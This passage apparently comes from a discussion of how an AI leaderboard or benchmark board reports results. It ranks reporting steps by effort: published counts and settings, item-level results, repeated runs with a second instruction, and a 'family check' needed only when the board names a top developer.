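Publishing the counts and the settings takes almost no work, since the operator already has both, and the item-level results require only one more file. Repeated runs and a second instruction take more work because the models have to answer the questions again. The family check takes the most work, and a board could leave it out if it stopped naming a top developer and made no other claims about developers.
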